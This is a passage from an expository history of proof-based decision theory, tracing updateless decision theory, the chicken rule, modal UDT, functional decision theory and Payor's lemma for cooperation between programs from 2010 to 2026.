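So far the agent has always had a payoff to compare for each action. Soares and Fallenstein expect proofs to be missing in worlds that involve chance or where other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

The designs handle a missing proof differently. Slepnev's August 2010 agent skips any action it has found no theorem about. His oracle agent is instructed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* waits for a proof about every action, so it may search forever. Soares and Fallenstein's agent returns the first policy on its list if it finds no proof about any of them.

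A commenter on the oracle agent suggested scoring an action at 0 when no payoff is provable for it. Slepnev accepted that the agent would then run, but he was uncomfortable calling its choice optimal. Worlds where some actions have no provable payoff often come from games with unequal players, and he didn't want to suggest that he had a good solution for those games. The choice of 0 is also arbitrary, because subtracting 100 from every payoff leaves an agent's preferences unchanged but can turn an action with no provable payoff from the worst option into the best.

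In one case on Slepnev's list, the right choice is obvious but the proofs are missing. Action A pays $5 and action B pays $10. Either way, the agent gets another $1 if anyone ever proves that PA is inconsistent. No program can compute the total, because it would have to wait forever to rule out the extra dollar. PA can't prove that B pays exactly $10 either, since that would mean proving its own consistency.

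Nesov proposed letting the agent use weaker conclusions. For example, if it can prove that A yields 5 or 6 and that B yields 10 or 11, it can choose B. Slepnev wanted to see a mechanical procedure that reached this answer. Another participant changed the payoffs to show that ranges aren't always enough. In the new version, A pays $5, plus $6 if anyone proves that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems checking an answer is fundamentally easier than finding one. B pays $10, plus $5 if anyone proves that P = NP. The ranges make B look better, since A yields 5 or 11 and B yields 10 or 15. But if a proof of P ≠ NP is nearly certain to come eventually, A is worth almost $11 and B little more than $10, which the agent can't work out without probabilities.

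Substitution can't handle the inconsistency bet, because the substituted program never finishes. When a world program does halt, substitution gives a figure for every action, though the figure may be wrong, whereas a proof search may find none.

### Truthful probabilities that mislead

In Dai's original design, the unspecified mathematical intuition module supplied probabilities. One could restore them by replacing the proof search with a function that assigns a probability to each statement of the form "if I take action *a*, the utility is *u*". The agent would multiply each utility by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the highest total.

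In the comments on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Fallenstein recalled once thinking that such a function could be rated by how much probability it gives to false statements. The example about misleading advice, in which `world()` returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 otherwise, was meant to show why this standard fails.

Suppose the function assigns 99% to "returning 1 yields 1" and 99% to "returning 2 yields 5", and puts the remaining 1% in each case on payoffs between 0 and 5. Returning 1 is then worth at most 1.04 and returning 2 at least 4.95, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements to which the function assigned 99% are now true, so the function scores very well by the proposed standard.

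Slepnev concluded that a module could be completely truthful and still be "evil". Proving that an agent with such a module chooses well would take many assumptions about the module's behavior, and he thought real mathematical intuition didn't satisfy them. The difficulty goes back to Dai's 2009 design. Substitution avoids it by never using the probability of a conditional about the agent. In simple worlds, proof search avoids it because the correct payoffs have short proofs and the chicken rule excludes any others.

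### A prior over logical worlds

In August 2012 Fallenstein gave a concrete definition of the missing probabilities:

1. Take every sentence of PA below some enormous length. A *logical world* labels each of these sentences true or false.
2. Go through a far larger number of PA's theorems, and discard every logical world that one of them shows to be contradictory.
3. Give all the remaining logical worlds the same probability. The probability of a sentence is the share of these worlds in which it is true.

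The agent also has a list of possible physical worlds. Each consists of a world program with an ordinary probability *p*, so uncertainty about the facts stays separate from uncertainty about mathematics. The agent compares policies, which give an action for every possible input. The expected utility of a policy *m* is the sum, over every world program and every utility *u* it might return, of

*p* × *u* × P(the program returns *u* | the agent follows *m*)

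The last factor is a conditional probability, which is undefined if the agent is certain not to follow *m*. Fallenstein therefore kept the chicken rule, under which the agent follows a policy if that policy has probability zero. If PA is sound, no policy has probability zero. The labelling that matches the truth always survives step 2, and if the agent followed *m*, "the agent follows *m*" would be true in that labelling and couldn't have probability zero.

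This agent always has a figure for every policy. In each surviving logical world, each program returns exactly one utility, so the probabilities for each program add up to 1. In Newcomb's problem, the correct payoffs have short proofs, so they hold in every surviving logical world and the misleading probabilities of the previous example can't arise. The construction requires that each world program provably halts if the agent does, so it doesn't cover the bet on PA's inconsistency as Slepnev stated it.

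Commenters asked what happens as the limits grow. If sentence length stays fixed while the number of theorems increases, every probability eventually settles. But PA can prove what the agent does, so every other policy eventually gets probability zero. The method therefore works only while the agent knows too little to predict itself. Fallenstein didn't know whether the settled probabilities would converge as the sentences got longer, and suspected that a strange enough encoding of the sentences could distort the results.

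One commenter thought this avoided the hard part, which is reconciling probabilities based on short proofs with certainties that come from long ones. Fallenstein replied that the more basic aim was to say what maximising expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean, in enough detail to prove something about how an agent would behave. Giving every logical world the same weight was a placeholder, for lack of a better idea. A later post, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, used the formalism to define a version of UDT that assigns values to actions without specifying an algorithm.

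## 2013 to 2026: provability logic and the return of interventions

After 2012, some researchers kept the proof search and looked for a better mathematical setting for it, while others went back to intervening on the agent's decision, as TDT had done in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* compares the two approaches, one based on graphs and the other on proof search. Both are attempts to reason about *counterpossibles*, or logically impossible suppositions.

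### Players written as formulas

No computer can run the oracle agents of 2011. A better way to study them came out of an April 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Patrick LaVictoire's LessWrong announcement of the resulting paper. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers programs that read each other's source code and then play the game once. It describes each program by a formula of *provability logic*, which adds the symbol □ to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". □P means "PA proves P". The characteristic axiom of this logic is Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P.

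The simplest interesting player is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Let A mean that the first player cooperates and B that the second does. A match between two FairBots is then the pair of equations A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. In each equation, the other player's move appears only inside a box, so the pair has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

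An ordinary program can find the solution by working through levels. Level 0 stands for the case where PA is inconsistent, so every statement of the form □P is true there. At each higher level, □P is true if P is true at all the levels below. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values are the true ones. Two FairBots cooperate at level 0, so they also cooperate at every higher level. Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot cooperates at level 0 but defects at every level after that. So the logic replaces the oracle, at least for agents that formulas of this kind can describe.

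Like Slepnev's July 2010 program, FairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot, which always cooperates. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot before it cooperates. PA is too weak to prove this about FairBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists amounts to showing that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against CooperateBot. Both FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating while the opponent defects.

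### Modal UDT

These players are designed for one game. In 2014 Slepnev put UDT itself into provability logic, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. In the simplest case, the agent's action is the truth value of a sentence A, and the agent wants a sentence O to be true. Slepnev defines A by A ↔ □(A → O). If O is the same as A, then A is true. If O is the negation of A, then A is true only if PA is inconsistent, so A is false and O is true. The agent gets what it wants in both cases, although neither sentence has a parameter that someone could vary.

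The general version, *modal UDT*, has a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes. In the form that Fallenstein used, it works like this:

```
def agent():
    for u in outcomes:                 # from best to worst
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":
                return a
    return default_action
```

The agent has no chicken rule, because the order of its search serves the same purpose. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some action *a*. PA then proves that *a* leads to the best outcome, so the search must end while the agent is still checking for actions that lead to that outcome. If the agent takes *a*, PA has proved a falsehood. Otherwise the agent takes an action earlier in the list that provably leads to the best outcome, and if PA is sound, it gets that outcome.

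Fallenstein pointed out in the comments that this is weaker than having no spurious proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent considers the $10 first. PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10, so the agent takes it on the first question. PA can prove that this happens, so it can also prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, and therefore that taking the $5 would also yield 10. That last proof is spurious but harmless. Either the agent gets the best possible outcome or there are no spurious proofs for it to find. An agent with the explicit rule has to be unpredictable to PA, whereas modal UDT can be predictable when it gets the best possible outcome.

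Slepnev said he could no longer remember why the chicken rule had been needed, and Fallenstein guessed that the alternative hadn't been obvious at the time. Searching from the best outcome down is close to the one strategy that Benson-Tilsen proved always works. Abram Demski noted that the rule is still useful for agents that use conditional probabilities.

### When modal UDT does as well as possible

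In November 2014 Fallenstein proved an optimality theorem for problems that are *provably extensional*, meaning that provability logic can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

The proof takes φ to be the true statement of which outcome each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. If it stops earlier, it has proved that some action leads to an outcome at least as good, and that proof is correct because the enlarged system is sound.

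Choosing φ this way comes close to giving the agent the answer. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein also proved. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory in this framework if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival would do and get. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that φ needn't mention the problem, and that a strong enough statement that PA is consistent is sufficient. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 does the same for PA+2, and for every provably extensional problem some PA+*n* is strong enough.

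The agent needs a proof system suited to the problem, because each agent has an "evil" problem on which it must fail. The evil problem rewards whoever acts differently from that agent. The agent can't act differently from itself, so it loses, while a program that always takes the other action wins. This example formalizes an argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone and shows that no decision theory does best on every fair problem. An evil problem aimed at modal UDT with PA is easy for modal UDT with a sufficiently strong PA+*n*, which can prove what the weaker agent does and do the opposite, but the stronger agent also has its own evil problem.

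Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs falls outside the theorem, because the contents of the box depend on both the agent's action and whether that action is provable. Letting an agent use stronger systems as it goes along doesn't guarantee a good result. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" agent that loses to a program with a fixed action. The agent looks for a proof of the outcome worth 10 while its system is too weak to prove the necessary consistency statement, then finds a proof of an outcome worth 5 and acts on that.

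### A good action that looks bad

In early 2015 Fallenstein found a more troubling failure of modal UDT, in a problem with two actions. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. If PA is sound, it can't prove this about an agent that takes action 1, so a program that always returns 1 gets the best outcome. But modal UDT takes action 2.

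The argument shows that PA proves the statement C, "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't":

1. Suppose PA proves C. By the rules of the problem, PA then proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the search can't have gone past that point. The agent must therefore have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the middle outcome.
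3. PA now links action 1 to two different outcomes, so it proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
4. So if PA proves C, C is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. If the agent took action 1, C would imply that PA had proved a falsehood. So the agent takes action 2.

Working through the levels gives the same answer and makes the fault easier to see:

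| Level | What decides the search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Everything is provable | 1 | Worst |
| **1** | "Action 2 gives the best outcome", since the agent didn't take action 2 at level 0 | 2 | Middle |
| **2 and above** | "Action 2 gives the middle outcome" | 2 | Middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and the exception applies. So when it considers what would happen if it took action 1, the only relevant cases are those where it has, in effect, played chicken. The same effect kept the D-first and C-first agents from cooperating in March 2013, but here it harms a single agent with no opponent.

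Here PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, so the agent gets no warning that anything is wrong. The designs of 2010 and 2011 were supposed to succeed in this situation. By contrast, if a problem rewards action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA proves nothing about either action, and one shouldn't expect the agent to choose well. The proof that the agent fails in the first problem applies only to modal UDT with PA, but one can write a similar problem for any stronger system. Because the first problem refers to whether the agent's action is provable, the optimality theorem probably doesn't cover it, though Fallenstein hadn't checked.

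### Setting the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares took the other direction in 2017 with *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's UDT and a successor to TDT.

FDT's central idea is *subjunctive dependence*. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function, even if neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model computes the agent's function, so if we suppose a different output, the prediction changes too. The model can be imperfect, although a purely deductive agent couldn't use an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

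The *smoking lesion problem* gives an example of something that doesn't depend on the function. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smokers get the cancer more often, but only because a lesion both makes people enjoy smoking and causes cancer. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of cancer. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so the probability of cancer is the same either way. Yudkowsky had earlier defended treating this problem differently from Newcomb's problem by imagining a causal decision theorist who could make binding commitments in advance. This agent would commit to taking one box before the predictor made its prediction, but would see no reason to commit to not smoking.

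Like subroutine substitution in 2009, FDT supposes a new output and follows the consequences. But where subroutine substitution replaces the text of marked calls in a world program, FDT replaces the output of an abstract function, so the change affects everything that computes the function, however its code is written. Under FDT, `agent()` and `agent2()` in Nesov's example therefore change together, even if nobody has marked `agent2()`.

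But someone still has to say which systems compute the function. In 2009 the person who wrote the world program did this by marking the calls, while in FDT whoever draws the graph decides which events get an arrow from the function's node. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full specification of FDT needs both a theory of non-trivial logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity. So Drescher's question about what made one of two world programs the right one also applies to FDT. The proof-based agents at least answered it mechanically, though not always well.

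Soares recalled that Dai didn't endorse FDT's graph-based way of reasoning about impossible suppositions and was holding out for something closer to evidential decision theory. In that approach, the agent would assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't worked out and condition on its own output as on any other uncertain fact. These probabilities would play much the same role that Dai gave the mathematical intuition module in 2009.

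### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz later published his main criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Some objections to functional decision theory (FDT) concern what it recommends. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT recommends not paying, because people who don't pay are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

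In another example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. When FDT considers a different output, it supposes that the output changes everywhere at once, including in his father's decision. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

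The technical objections are more relevant to computing what follows from a choice. FDT requires the agent to suppose something mathematically false, and Schwarz knows of no good model for this. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

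Probabilities don't help. If an agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, it is certain of statements that together refute its supposition, so its beliefs are no longer a coherent set of probabilities. It is also unclear what else the supposition changes, such as whether FDT would still give the same answers to all other problems if it gave a different answer to one.

Schwarz sets aside the difference between truth and provability, saying it won't help. It does help for the proof-based agents, because the chicken rule limits what a sound system can prove about an action. But FDT has no such rule, so the objection stands against the theory as Yudkowsky and Soares present it.

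Schwarz also asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition seems to work for a predictor that examines whichever agent it meets. It is less clear that it works for a twin, because if I were a different kind of agent, my twin might or might not be different too. FDT left open how to decide which.

### The chicken rule rediscovered

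In February 2023 a LessWrong post, *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, proposed a way to prevent explosion in a proof-based version of FDT. For each action, the agent searches PA's proofs in order of length for one showing that the action leads to some particular utility. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action immediately. Once it has a utility for every action, it takes the one with the highest utility.

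This guarantees that any proof that the agent won't take an action is longer than the shortest proof of that action's utility, so the agent can't derive the utility by explosion. The post suggests that the agent could look further, perhaps another 100 symbols, for extra protection. It also jokingly offers a version for humans, in which anyone who concludes "I definitely would not jump into this lake" while considering a swim must jump in at once.

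Nesov replied that the idea was the chicken rule, which dated from 2011. Nesov added that the formulation in provability logic doesn't need the rule, and that a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the result without an oracle. The post's author acknowledged the earlier work in an added note, and said that giving the programs an oracle had seemed like cheating.

The proposal is closest to Slepnev's March 2012 agent, but with the kind of narrow margin that Nesov had argued against at the time.

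### Payor's lemma

The same month, Critch published *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which bases cooperation on a lemma by James Payor. The lemma says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
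5. □(□x → x), because PA has now proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't need a sentence constructed to refer to itself. Critch estimates that it makes proofs of cooperation about three times shorter.

Critch applies the lemma to a group. Let E be the statement that everyone cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove that E would be true if all the members could prove E. Together, these conditions give the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so everyone provably cooperates.

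For two players, Payor's condition is A ↔ □(□A → B). The first player cooperates exactly when it can prove that if it provably cooperates, the second player will cooperate. A comment on Critch's post compares this to causal surgery. When Alice thinks about Bob thinking about Alice, she can stop the regress by treating Bob's conclusion about her as something she controls. The comment calls □A → B a "poor man's counterfactual", since it is still a material conditional and is therefore true whenever Alice defects.

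Payor's condition also seems better suited to probabilities. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) interprets □x as "x has a probability above some fixed threshold". The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses the rule that if □(x → y) and □x hold, so does □y, but this rule can fail under that interpretation. With a threshold of 0.9, x and "if x then y" can each have probability 0.91 while y has probability 0.82. Payor's proof uses the rule only when "if x then y" is a theorem, in which case y is at least as probable as x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) extended the result to a logic that can express statements about its own probabilities.

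Demski returned to the comparison in November 2025, in *Comparing Payor and Löb*. Proof-based UDT can be seen as a general procedure built on Löb's theorem, since the agent looks for the best outcome that its own action would bring about. But its results are fragile, because whether two agents cooperate can depend on whether an agent uses PA or PA+1, which shouldn't matter much to someone who is nearly sure that both are sound. Löb's theorem also doesn't carry over to uncertain beliefs. You can be confident that your opinion about x is accurate without thinking x likely, for example because you think x very unlikely.

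Demski would like a general decision procedure based on Payor's lemma instead. Critch's rule applies only to games in which someone has already said which action counts as cooperating, so it isn't general. Demski proposed an analogous procedure but wasn't sure it was the right one. His procedure appears to be closely related to the existing one when provability replaces probability, but the argument for this uses Löb's theorem and so fails in the probabilistic case, which is the one that matters. LessWrong's reference entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic application as something that might work out.

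### The same FairBot again

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, posted in March 2026, treated the player defined by Payor's condition as a new kind of FairBot. In July its author announced that this player is equivalent to the original FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) adds that the rule in Slepnev's July 2010 post, to cooperate if the two players provably make the same move, is also equivalent to FairBot.

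The choice of definition still affects how easy the reasoning is to follow. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (August 2026) puts Payor's condition into words. I *betray* you if I defect even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player defects only if it can't rule out that its opponent betrays it. If you are fair and have a proof that I cooperate, you can rule out that I betray you, so you cooperate. So a fair player never betrays anyone, and two players who know each other to be fair both cooperate.

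With the original definition, mutual defection looks as self-consistent as mutual cooperation until Löb's theorem rules it out. Showing that the two definitions are equivalent still requires the theorem.

A commenter, working with the AI model Claude, considered a player that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, this player cooperates with itself and is unexploitable, but PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against the new player.

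One proposal for building a PrudentBot from Payor's condition was a player that should cooperate if its opponent would respond to a proof that the player cooperates by cooperating, and to a proof that it defects by defecting. Such attempts ran into a familiar difficulty. The proof that FairBot defects against a player that provably defects requires the assumption that PA is consistent, but the new player would have to prove FairBot's defection within PA.

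After *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, its author stopped writing players as formulas and proposed starting from an algorithm with two parts. A "quant" searches for proofs and reports what each action would lead to, and a "manager" acts on the first report. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manager cooperates only if the report predicts that the opponent will make the same move. Proving what the manager will do requires assuming that the proof system is consistent, because otherwise the quant might find more than one report.
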